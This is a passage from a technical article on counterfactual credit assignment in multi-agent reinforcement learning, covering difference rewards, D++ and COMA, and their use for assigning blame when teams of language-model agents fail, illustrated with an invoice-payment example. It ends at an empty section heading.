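# Counterfactual credit assignment in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and its use for assigning blame in language-model agent teams

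## Shared rewards, credit and blame

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that preceded a high score. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several programs, called agents, that act in the same environment. In its cooperative form, every agent receives the same number, the team reward. For example, warehouse robots might share a reward of 1 for each order that leaves on time. Because only the team has a score, the training method has to work out how much each agent contributed. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

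Counterfactual credit assignment scores an agent by the difference between the actual outcome and the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened had that agent alone acted differently. Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines such as COMA both use this comparison. The main alternative, value decomposition, learns the team's value as a combination of one value per agent.

Researchers devised these methods for training. Engineers have since begun to build teams of language-model agents, and when a team fails, they need to find out what to repair. A blame score, which measures an agent's part in a bad outcome, looks much like a credit score with its sign reversed. How similar the two are depends on how the agents' actions combine to produce the outcome.

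### Learning from one team reward

For example, two agents might handle a $480 invoice from a telephone provider. One agent, the amount reader, extracts the sum. At the same time the other, the account picker, chooses the account to charge. The payment then goes to the bank, which rejects one transfer in ten for reasons unrelated to either agent. The team reward is 1 if the provider receives the right sum from the right account, and 0 otherwise.

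Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard vocabulary for teams like this one. The state is the true situation at a given moment, here the arrival of this particular invoice. Agents often see only part of the state, so each acts on the history of what it has observed and done. Its policy is the rule that turns this history into an action, or into probabilities over several actions. A joint action is the list of what every agent did, such as (right sum, wrong account). After each joint action the world moves to a new state and the team receives a reward, which may be zero. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Writing $\pi$ for all the agents' policies together, the expected return is the average over the runs that chance could produce:

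$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the team reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes late rewards count for less.

The action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the expected return if the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ and follow their policies from then on. Amato defines it on the agents' joint history, since they may not see the state, but the two definitions are equivalent for one fully visible invoice. For the invoice, $Q$ is 0.9 for (right sum, right account), because the bank rejects a tenth of these payments, and 0 for the other three joint actions. Suppose the amount reader is right in 90 percent of runs and the account picker, independently, in 80 percent. The expected return is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, this is the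 share of invoices the team pays correctly.

When the amount reader reads the sum correctly, the team reward is still 0 in 28 percent of runs, because the other agent errs or the bank refuses the transfer. These runs make up about 72 percent of all runs that end in 0, so a rule that punished the amount reader after every failure would mostly punish correct work. The problem is worse in larger teams. If an agent had ten teammates, each right 90 percent of the time, the team would succeed in only about 35 percent of the runs in which that agent was correct, even if the bank never refused a transfer.

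Averaging over many runs eventually reveals the difference, because a correct reading earns 0.72 on average and a misreading earns 0. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove a version of this for teams in which a mechanism such as a router selects one agent's output. Giving every agent the team reward follows the right gradient, so the updates push the team's expected reward upwards on average, but each agent's update also includes random variation from all the other agents. They then studied signals that subtract from the reward a reference value unaffected by the agent's own output. These signals keep the team's gradient, so they can help only by reducing this noise. In a pre-registered experiment with nine agents, one such signal produced faster learning than the plain team reward and tolerated a learning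 rate (the size of each update) twice as large.

An action's average reward also changes when teammates' behavior changes. If the account picker got worse and chose correctly only half the time, a correct reading of the sum would earn 0.45 on average, down from 0.72. In the late 1990s, in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier distinguished learners that ignore the other agents from learners that try to estimate the value of joint actions and their teammates' strategies. A learner that ignores its teammates cannot represent why its own action lost value.

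### Teams of language models

A language model produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program runs it in a loop. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as observation, reasoning, action and reflection. The model receives input, retrieves relevant information from memory, plans, calls an outside tool such as a database or payment system, and stores the result for the next round. A team consists of several such agents with different roles.

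In the simplest arrangement, the agents take turns. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, describe a run as a series of decision points. At each one, a single role reads a context that the system assembles from what the team has written so far, then adds one message. The record also includes each choice of who goes next. After the last message, the team receives one reward for its final output. The previous section's terms carry over with small adjustments. Amato reports work that treats the prompt as the agent's observation and the agent's complete response as one action. In a team that takes turns, the joint action for a whole run is the list of all the messages, and later messages can depend on earlier ones.

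A trace is the record of messages, tool calls and results from one run, and a failure is harder to explain when the trace is incomplete. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failures from an earlier collection whose logs held only the agents' outputs. They concluded that in at least 21 percent of these failures, a developer could not reliably work out who was responsible. Without the inputs, a developer can't tell whether an agent gave a wrong answer to a clear instruction or a sensible answer to a garbled one. For their own traces, they recorded the team's configuration and, for each step, the agent's identity, its full input, its output and any logs from its tools.

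Many real teams are larger than this and work in parallel. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, collected companies' published figures. The Chinese lab Moonshot reported up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for its model Kimi K2.5. For K2.6 it reported up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, so a single reward at the end would give the team very little to learn from.

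Moonshot's engineers avoided this problem by freezing the subagents and training only the orchestrator, the agent that divides up the task. Their report, Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), notes that a correct final answer does not mean every subagent worked flawlessly, and that a failure does not mean they all erred. Freezing the subagents meant the engineers did not have to decide how much credit each one deserved, but it also meant the subagents did not improve. More recently, *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a way to train both. The main agent learns from the team's result, while a judge assesses what each subagent's report contributed. A helpful subagent is not penalized when the team does badly, a harmful one is not rewarded when the team does well, and one whose effect is unclear receives the team's result. The subagents' training therefore depends on the judge's opinion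 of their reports. Methods that measure the counterfactual directly were still scarce in the spring of 2026. Among the 84 works in Zhang's collection, only two attached a learning signal to individual messages, and only one of those estimated a message's value by comparing it with alternatives.

### Training and diagnosis

Training aims to change each agent so that the team does better over many future runs. A credit score can be badly wrong about any particular run and still be useful, provided its errors cancel out over thousands of runs. The amount reader in the invoice team can receive many undeserved penalties and still learn to read amounts correctly.

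The purpose of diagnosis is to identify what was at fault in a failure that has already happened. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) write that research on counterfactual credit assignment aims to make an agent learn more efficiently, whereas they are concerned with accountability for one specific outcome. With only one failed run, errors in the blame score cannot be averaged out.

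*Agents that Matter* (2026) distinguishes the study of single traces from attribution across a whole system. The same three researchers had earlier studied system-level attribution in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), which defines a team's inefficiency as the expected return of the best possible joint policy minus the expected return of the policies the agents actually follow. For the invoice team, the best possible value is 0.9, since no agent can prevent the bank's rejections, and the actual value is 0.648. This leaves an inefficiency of 0.252 to distribute as blame. Because this number describes the team's average performance, it would be of little help in explaining why last Tuesday's payment went astray.

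Most work on diagnosing failures in language-model teams concerns single runs and aims to help developers find which component to fix. Diagnosis by hand is slow. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 184 annotated failures. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labeling them, and each felt unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels. Often several agents had made mistakes. In those cases, the researchers blamed the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success.

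*Seeing the Whole Elephant* instead assigns blame to the point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier meant to catch inventions lets it through, the verifier is responsible, because the team could still have recovered until then. Under the earliest-mistake rule, the agent that invented the fact would be responsible, assuming that correcting it would have saved the run. Both rules are defensible, so people who agree on what happened in a trace can still blame different agents.

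Judgments about responsibility for errors are sometimes used in training as well as diagnosis. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on such judgments, applied to the successive decisions of a single agent. In its example, an agent selects the wrong item in a shop, checks that item's stock, and continues even after the shop has revealed the mismatch. The stock check receives no penalty of its own because it inherits the first error. The original selection and the failure to correct it share one penalty equally. The researchers call the equal split a neutral convention, and adopt it because each decision's causal contribution cannot be determined from one recorded run. A developer who has only the trace faces the same limitation.

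### Three ways to fail at paying an invoice

Teams of agents already do this kind of clerical work. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) describes a three-agent team for reconciling invoices, in which one agent processes the incoming documents and another makes the final decision. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examines an automated workflow in which the amount and vendor that a model extracts from an invoice determine where the invoice goes next and what enters the database. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports a trial on nine invoices from three vendors, in which a layer of checking agents caught three extraction errors. Without the check, the system would have passed on tables that looked well formed but had gaps in critical fields.

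The running example simplifies such a team. The team reward is 1 for a correct payment and 0 for anything else, and the bank now accepts every transfer. In each case two agents matter, each with two possible actions, and the other agents do their work correctly.

The first case is a joint failure, which happens only if both agents err. A telephone provider has billed $4,800 for a service that costs $480. Two agents check the bill against the contract, and the team pays the correct amount if either notices the discrepancy.

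| | Checker B catches the error | Checker B misses the error |
|---|---|---|
| Checker A catches the error | 1 | 1 |
| Checker A misses the error | 1 | 0 |

In the failed run, both checkers miss the same problem with the bill, but the two rules give different answers about who is to blame. If checker A goes first, A is to blame under the earliest-mistake rule, because catching the problem then would have prevented the bad payment. Under the inevitability rule, checker B is to blame, because B had the last chance to catch it.

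In the second case, the failure is overdetermined because two agents err and either error alone would have caused it. The amount reader misreads the sum, and the account picker picks the wrong account.

| | Right account | Wrong account |
|---|---|---|
| Right sum | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong sum | 0 | 0 |

This is the team from the worked example above, without the bank's rejections. The failed run is in the bottom right cell, and if only one of the two errors were fixed, the provider would still receive a wrong payment.

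In the third case, one agent records a sum as 48000, meaning cents, and a payment agent reads the figure as dollars and sends a hundred times too much. The payment would have been correct if both had used cents or both had used dollars. This is a mismatch failure, in which each agent acts acceptably on its own but their choices are incompatible.

| | Payment agent reads cents | Payment agent reads dollars |
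|---|---|---|
| Writer uses cents | 1 | 0 |
| Writer uses dollars | 0 | 1 |

Game theorists call each of the two successful cells an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own action. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes in "Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" that when there are several equilibria, it is often unclear what an agent should do, even if it knows every outcome and what each is worth. Even with this whole table, the writer has no reason to prefer cents to dollars unless it knows what the payment agent will do.

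The team reward is 0 in all three failed runs. The cases differ in the other three cells, which show the results of joint actions the team did not take. Later sections run each method on these tables.

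## Difference rewards: replacing one agent's action with a default

In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA's Ames Research Center studied how to design rewards for very large groups of learning programs. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they assumed little or no central control and a single "world utility", their term for the team reward, which rates whatever the whole group does. They wanted to know what reward to give each agent so that the team reward rises when every agent tries to increase its own.

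The noise in a shared reward, already a problem for the two-agent invoice team, becomes severe in a large group. For example, a warehouse might have 100 robots that each deliver their parcel half the time, independently of the others, with a team reward equal to the number of parcels delivered. One robot's delivery adds 1 to the reward, while the total from the other 99 has a standard deviation of about 5. A robot comparing a route that always works with one that never does would need about 200 trials of each to reduce the standard error of the comparison to 0.5. If it also knew how many parcels the team would have delivered without it, it would need only one trial of each.

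The difference reward performs this subtraction. Write $\mathbf{a}$ for the joint action, $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $c_i$ for agent $i$'s default action, the fixed substitute for what it really did. Then

$$D_i(\mathbf{a}) = r(\mathbf{a}) - r(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)$$

*Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) calls this the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Later papers mostly call it the difference reward.

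### Alignment and learnability

An agent that pursues its own number might do something that hurts the team. Difference rewards rule this out in one important case. Suppose agent $i$ switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ while everyone else's action stays the same:

$$D_i(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i') - D_i(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i) = \big[r(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i') - r(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)\big] - \big[r(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i) - r(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)\big]$$

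$$= r(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i') - r(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i)$$

The subtracted term does not contain agent $i$'s real action, so it stays the same when only that agent switches actions. Any switch that raises $D_i$ therefore raises the team reward by the same amount. This holds for any default, even a poor one, that does not depend on the agent's real action.

Wolpert and Tumer call a reward with this property "factored", and later authors usually call it "aligned". An agent's reward is factored if, for any two situations that differ only in that agent's behavior, its reward is at least as high in the first as in the second exactly when the team reward is. Giving every agent the team reward trivially meets this condition.

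Alignment applies only when one agent switches at a time. In the mismatch failure, where the writer uses cents and the payment agent reads dollars, either agent would gain 1 by switching alone. If both switch at once, the writer uses dollars and the payment agent reads cents, so the payment is still wrong. Alignment also doesn't guarantee that the team finds the best joint action, and the team can settle in a poor equilibrium.

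The second criterion is learnability, which is how strongly an agent's reward responds to its own behavior compared with everyone else's. In Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, the local version of this quantity is a ratio of two gradients. With $g_i$ for agent $i$'s reward, $z_i$ for its own state and $z_{-i}$ for the states of the others, the ratio is

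$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{z_i}\, g_i \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{z_{-i}}\, g_i \rVert}$$

A high value means that the agent can easily see the effect of its actions. In the warehouse, the difference reward removes the other robots' deliveries, so the denominator is zero. This happens only because the team's reward is the sum of the parcels each robot delivers. In general, no reward scheme can be aligned and also make every agent's reward independent of the others' actions. Wolpert and Tumer compare the two criteria to pay in a company. Stock options align employees with the firm, but in a large firm each employee struggles to see how their own work affects the share price.

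The choice of default does not affect alignment, but it does affect learnability. Wolpert and Tumer therefore looked for the best quantity to subtract. Under some approximations, it is the average team reward over the agent's own possible actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each of them. With $\pi_i(a_i')$ for the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i'$, the result is the aristocrat utility:

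$$AU_i(\mathbf{a}) = r(\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i')\, r(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')$$

For the invoice team, suppose the account is right and the amount reader is correct 90 percent of the time. A correct reading scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and a misreading scores 0 − 0.9 = −0.9.

The aristocrat utility becomes inconsistent once an agent starts learning from it, because the agent's behavior changes and no longer matches the action probabilities used in its average. COMA uses the same form and recomputes the average as the policy changes. Wolpert and Tumer avoided the problem by using a fixed default close to the agent's average action.

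### Sixty agents and one bar

They tested these ideas on a version of the economist W. Brian Arthur's bar problem. Each week, 60 agents independently choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. If $x$ agents come on a given night, that night adds $x e^{-x/3}$ to the team reward, so a night adds the most with three visitors and almost nothing with thirty. Spreading the agents evenly over the week gives a total of about 3.4. The best possible total is about 6.6, reached when six nights get three visitors each and the other 42 agents crowd into the seventh.

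The learning rule was deliberately simple. Each agent estimated the reward for each of its seven options, giving more weight to recent weeks, and chose at random in a way that favored the better options. Wolpert and Tumer compared the plain team reward with difference rewards that used three defaults: staying at home, attending every night, and an artificial average action of a seventh of a visit each night. The agents could not choose any of the three. In other variants of the game, each agent attended between two and six nights a week. The results were averages over 20 runs.

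Using the average action as the default gave good results in every variant, and in the one-night game the agents quickly reached the best possible total. Staying at home came fairly close, but did slightly worse as agents attended more nights. Attending every night was a poor default when agents attended few nights, but it caught up when they attended six of seven, because it was then nearly the same as the average action. The plain team reward did badly in every variant, even though it is perfectly aligned. In a related test with up to a few hundred agents, it was adequate for small groups but got worse as they grew.

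Staying at home works fairly well as a default because the terms for all the nights an agent did not attend cancel out of the formula, leaving only the effect of one more visitor on its own night. An agent that joins a night with three visitors scores about −0.05, because the fourth visitor makes the night slightly worse. An agent on the overcrowded night scores almost exactly 0, so it has no reason to leave, even though the night is very unpleasant.

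Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found the same ordering in a similar game with 100 agents on a five-section beach. Agents rewarded for the enjoyment of their own section did worst. Agents that learned from the team reward did significantly better, and agents with difference rewards did significantly better still.

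### The three failed payments

For a failed run, the obvious default is what the agent should have done. In the joint failure, each checker should have caught the overcharge. If checker A had caught it, the team reward would have been 1, so A's score is 0 − 1 = −1. The same calculation gives −1 for checker B.

In the overdetermined failure, correcting just one error still leaves the payment wrong, so the amount reader and the account picker each score 0 − 0 = 0.

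The mismatch failure has no obvious default, since cents and dollars are both acceptable. If the default is dollars, replacing the writer's choice makes the two agents match, so the writer scores −1. The payment agent already reads dollars, so replacing its choice changes nothing and it scores 0. If the default is cents, the scores are reversed.

| Failed run | Default action | Scores |
|---|---|---|
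| Joint failure | Catch the error | Checker A −1, checker B −1 |
| Overdetermined failure | Right sum, right account | Amount reader 0, account picker 0 |
| Mismatch failure | Dollars | Writer −1, payment agent 0 |
| Mismatch failure | Cents | Writer 0, payment agent −1 |

The zeros in the overdetermined failure are a serious problem for diagnosis, because a developer who read them as blame would conclude that neither agent needed repair, although both made plain mistakes. The zeros do less harm in training. The account picker is right in 80 percent of runs, and in those runs a misread sum scores −1, so the amount reader still gets a training signal against misreading. In the joint failure, the scores total −2 although the team lost only 1, because difference rewards don't have to add up to the team's loss.

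The reversal in the mismatch case follows from the same cancellation that makes the method aligned. When the payment agent reads dollars, a default of dollars gives the writer −1 for writing cents and 0 for writing dollars. A default of cents gives it 0 for cents and 1 for dollars. Dollars score 1 more than cents under either default, and a learning agent needs only this difference. But someone assigning blame for a single run uses the score itself, which depends on the default.

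A company could settle the matter with a written rule that all amounts are in dollars. The writer would then have broken the rule, and −1 would be a reasonable score for the writer. But the company would have to supply that rule, because it can't be derived from the payoff table.

### Choosing the default

Researchers often use a null action as the default, so the agent does nothing. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer note in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* that other defaults are possible as long as they do not depend on the agent's chosen action. In some tasks, the null action is equivalent to removing the agent from the team, and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes a whole language-model agent in this way. Wolpert and Tumer connect the null default to an idea from economics, in which each participant's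 payoff includes its costs and benefits to others.

A null default can give odd results when every agent is necessary. If the amount reader does nothing, no payment goes out and the team reward is 0. The amount reader therefore scores 1 − 0 = 1 when the payment succeeds and 0 − 0 = 0 when it fails, so it can receive credit but never blame under this default. It scores 0 even when the account picker is right and the payment fails only because the amount reader misread the sum.

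The average action worked well as a default in the bar game because attendance is a quantity, so the reward function could take a seventh of a visit as input. An agent that picks an account can't pick a fraction of one, so the designer has to use one real action as the default or average the rewards over several, as the aristocrat utility does.

Choosing the default by hand also requires knowledge of the task. Huang (2027, published online in 2026), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, instead draws the default at random from the agent's stored past actions. Frequent actions are drawn more often, so the default changes with the agent's behavior. A critic, a learned model that predicts future reward from a state and a joint action, then estimates what that reward would have been under the default.

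Huang tested the method in a driving simulator, with teams of two to seven vehicles steering past oncoming traffic. Early in training, the default actions for two of the vehicles were mostly close to straight ahead. After 100,000 episodes, these defaults had shifted left because the vehicles had learned to steer left around the obstacles. With three vehicles and two obstacles, the trained team's collision rate was 0.067, compared with 0.759 for QMIX, a value decomposition method.

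That comparison gives the new method an advantage, because QMIX had only five coarse commands, such as "left lane" and "slower", while Huang's vehicles could steer at any angle. A second test in the same scenario is better evidence because all the versions in it could steer freely. Huang's default did better than both a fixed default of steering straight ahead and the average of 32 stored actions. Each experiment had only three independent runs.

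When the default is based on an agent's habits, the agent can escape blame for habitual errors. Suppose an amount reader misreads every invoice from one provider. Its default for those invoices will also be a misreading, so its score will be 0 each time. In the mismatch failure, a writer that nearly always uses cents will usually get cents as its default and so escape blame. The scores then measure how far each agent departed from its usual behavior, which is useful to know but may have little to do with which agent was wrong.

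### Estimating a reward that never happened

Whatever the default, computing a difference reward requires $r(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)$, the reward for a joint action the team did not take. This is easy in the bar game because the team reward has a known formula that depends only on attendance numbers. Most tasks have no such formula. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) says that difference rewards have high learnability but may be impractical because they require knowledge of the system's state.

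One option is to reset a simulator to the same state and try the default action. Huang points out that this requires repeated access to the simulator, and the number of simulations grows dramatically when states vary continuously. A team of 50 agents needs up to 50 extra simulations for every joint action, one for each agent. When actions have delayed effects, each simulation has to run to the end.

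Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, showed how to avoid rerunning the system when it evolves by simple rules. If the rules are linear, one can use the observed history to calculate what remains after subtracting an agent's initial action and everything that followed from it. In simulations with 50 agents, they also tried rewards that were not quite aligned with the team reward but gave each agent a clearer signal. These consistently did better than the aligned rewards, so it may be worth giving up strict alignment for a clearer signal.

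An earlier shortcut from Wolpert and Tumer replaces everything the agent's action affected with fixed values and applies the reward function to the edited history. This avoids predicting how the system would have behaved, but the edited history may be impossible. In a language-model team that takes turns, this could mean replacing every later message, which would leave little of the run to evaluate.

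Researchers can also train a model to predict the team reward, which works when the agents have tried enough different joint actions to provide data. Dixit, Airiau and Tumer (2020) note in *Gaussian Processes as Multiagent Reward Models* that if success requires several agents to act together, they may never succeed, and the model will have no examples of success to learn from.

### When no single change makes a difference

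Roboticists call a task tightly coupled when it requires several agents to do the right thing at the same time. Zerbel and Tumer, in *The Power of Suggestion*, give the example of a table that takes at least three robots to lift. If one robot tries alone, the table stays on the floor and the team reward is 0, just as it would be if that robot did nothing. Its difference reward is therefore 0, the same as for a robot that never went near the table.

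Robots will seldom all try to lift the table at the same time by chance. If each robot tries in one out of ten attempts, three robots will try together about once in a thousand attempts. For a task that needs six robots, this falls to about once in a million.

Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, proposed adding imagined partners. An ordinary difference reward compares the world with the agent to the world without it. D++ compares the world as it is with a world that contains extra copies of the agent, all doing the same thing in the same place. For $n$ copies, the reward is

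$$D_{++}^{n}(i) = \frac{r(\mathbf{a} \text{ with } n \text{ copies of agent } i) - r(\mathbf{a})}{n}$$

For the robot lifting alone, adding one copy is not enough, so the reward is 0. Adding two copies makes three robots, which is enough to lift the table, so the reward is (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5. If another real robot is already lifting, one copy is enough and the reward is 1. Dividing by $n$ therefore gives a larger reward to actions that are closer to success. Setting $n$ to −1 removes one agent and gives the ordinary difference reward.

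D++ fails where difference rewards work. Once three real robots are lifting, D++ is 0 because an extra copy adds nothing, while each robot's ordinary difference reward is 1. The training program therefore calculates both rewards. It uses the ordinary difference reward if it is at least as large as the reward with the maximum number of copies. Otherwise, it adds copies one at a time until the reward rises.

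Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ in a simulated exploration task with 12 robots and 10 points of interest. A point counted only if three robots observed it, or six in a harder version. They also tested teams of nine robots of different types, with 15 points that each required a particular mix of types. Robots trained with D++ did better than those trained with the team reward or ordinary difference rewards.

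The partial rewards mean that D++ is no longer aligned with the team reward. A robot lifting alone gets 0.5 although it has not raised the team reward. Zerbel and Tumer describe a related difficulty with targets that have several sides, each of which needs its own observer. An agent watching one side of a hexagon needs five more partners, and one watching a side of a triangle needs two. If success at the triangle is worth 1 and at the hexagon 3, D++ gives the first agent 0.6 and the second 0.5. The agents are then drawn to the hexagon, even if five partners will almost never turn up. Zerbel and Tumer address this by adding a supervisor that suggests which imagined partners to add. For the hexagon, it can suggest partners that do nothing, which removes the partial reward.

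Copies of an agent are also unsuitable partners when the task needs different skills. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer found that agents using ordinary D++ failed to coordinate in mixed teams of rovers. Their alternative method learns which types of partner tend to produce a reward, and it outperformed a random choice of partners by more than 40 percent.

Calculating D++ requires estimating what the team would earn if hypothetical agents joined it, which takes several evaluations of the reward function at every learning step. Dixit, Airiau and Tumer replaced the reward function with a model that predicts the reward and estimates its own uncertainty. Their method adds a bonus where the uncertainty is high, so untried joint actions look promising until the agents have explored them. It performed comparably to a system with access to the true reward function.

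Other researchers have handled tight coupling by changing how agents practice or explore. Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer (2019) started agents on easier tasks in *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, then gradually increased the size of the area and the number of agents each subtask required. On most of their tasks, agents learned only with this gradual training. Adding difference rewards improved performance in most cases, by up to 56 percent. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses a counterfactual comparison to reward exploration itself. This improved results even when there was only one point to observe and the team reward was either 0 or 1.

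In an overdetermined failure, as in the table, correcting one agent changes nothing. Ordinary D++ does not help, because extra copies of the amount reader would all have the same wrong sum and the payment would still fail. It would help to imagine an account picker that chooses the right account. With that partner, a wrong sum gives 0 and a right sum gives 1, so the amount reader scores −1. The account picker likewise scores −1 when paired with an imagined amount reader that has the right sum. However, calculating either score requires changing the other agent's action as well, which means comparing two runs that never took place.

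## COMA: comparing an action with the agent's own average

Difference rewards require the designer to choose a default action for each agent and find out what reward the team would have received with it. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) proposed COMA (short for counterfactual multi-agent), a training method that avoids both tasks. A critic estimates the rewards of joint actions the team did not take, and the agent's own average behavior replaces the default action, as in the aristocrat utility.

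### One critic for the whole team

COMA is an actor-critic method. The actor is an agent's policy, and the critic here is a neural network whose predictions determine which actions become more likely during training.

In COMA, all the agents share one critic. Its inputs are the joint action and the true state, or all the agents' histories if the state is unavailable. Each actor uses only its own agent's history. The agents need the critic only during training, so it can use information that none of them will have afterward. Training adjusts the critic as runs come in, bringing its predictions closer to the rewards that followed.

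A central critic does not divide up the credit by itself. If every agent learned from $Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the expected return before anyone has acted, they would all still get the same score. COMA instead subtracts a different amount for each agent:

$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is agent $i$'s history. To compute the sum, the training program holds the teammates' actions fixed and computes the critic's prediction for each action agent $i$ could have taken. It then averages these predictions, weighting each by the probability that agent $i$'s policy gives the action. Agent $i$'s advantage, $A_i$, is the critic's prediction for the action the agent took minus this average.

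For example, in the invoice team without the bank's rejections, the amount reader is right in 90 percent of runs and the account picker in 80 percent, so $V$ is 0.72. With a perfect critic, the two signals are as follows.

| Outcome | Q − V, both agents | COMA, amount reader | COMA, account picker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Right sum, wrong account | −0.72 | 0 | −0.80 |
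| Wrong sum, right account | −0.72 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Both wrong | −0.72 | 0 | 0 |

When only the account is wrong, $Q - V$ penalizes the amount reader for a correct reading. COMA gives it 0, because the payment would have failed whatever amount it read. Over many runs, a correct reading receives the same average credit from both signals, 0.8 × 0.28 − 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.08 with $Q - V$ and 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 with COMA.

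The formula requires a prediction for every alternative action, which could take a lot of computation. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and a network with one output for each would be impractical to train. Foerster and colleagues instead gave the network the teammates' actions as input and one output for each action of the agent being evaluated. A single pass then produces all ten predictions in the sum, and the passes for all five agents can run in one batch. If actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the program can average over a sample of them.

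### Why the baseline does not change the average update

Training moves the parameters $\theta_i$ of agent $i$'s policy in the direction

$$g_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\; A_i(s, \mathbf{a})\big]$$

The gradient of $\log \pi_i$ points in the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. The advantage scales the step, and a negative advantage reverses it.

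Write $b_i(s, \mathbf{a}_{-i})$ for the baseline, the sum that COMA subtracts. Its share of the update is the average of $-b_i \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i$. To find that average, fix the state, the histories and the teammates' actions, and let only agent $i$'s action vary. The baseline does not depend on that action, so it comes out in front of the sum:

$$b_i \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = b_i \sum_{a_i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = b_i\, \nabla_{\theta_i} 1 = 0$$

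The first step holds because the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity. The second holds because an agent's action probabilities add up to 1 whatever its parameters. Since the result is 0 for every state and every choice the teammates might make, it is also 0 on average.

The proof also shows how COMA avoids the inconsistency in the aristocrat utility. The baseline changes as the policy changes, but its average contribution to each update is zero, so these changes do not bias learning. Foerster and colleagues also prove that training reaches a local optimum under standard assumptions, such as a critic that adapts faster than the policies, though that optimum may be a poor equilibrium.

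### Results in StarCraft

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft. The game cannot be set to an arbitrary state and rerun, which rules out computing difference rewards by simulation. Each unit had its own agent, which could see only within the unit's weapon range. The game's built-in program controlled an opposing army of the same size. The team reward was the damage dealt minus half the damage taken, plus 10 points for each kill and a large bonus for winning.

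They trained each method 35 times on each of four maps. Two of the alternatives had central critics. One used $Q - V$, and the other had a critic that predicted only $V$. In two others, each agent learned independently with a critic that saw only that agent's history. The table gives average win rates in percent and includes only the better of the two independent methods.

| Map | Independent critics | Central critic, V only | Central critic, Q − V | COMA | Hand-written rule |
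|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 67 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 36 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The comparison with $Q - V$ isolates the effect of the counterfactual baseline, since both methods use a central critic that predicts $Q$. COMA was ahead by 4 to 10 points, but the two 95 percent confidence intervals overlapped on every map except the wraith map. On the mixed map, COMA's average was well below that of a simple rule that sends every unit forward and concentrates fire on one enemy at a time.

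### Later benchmarks

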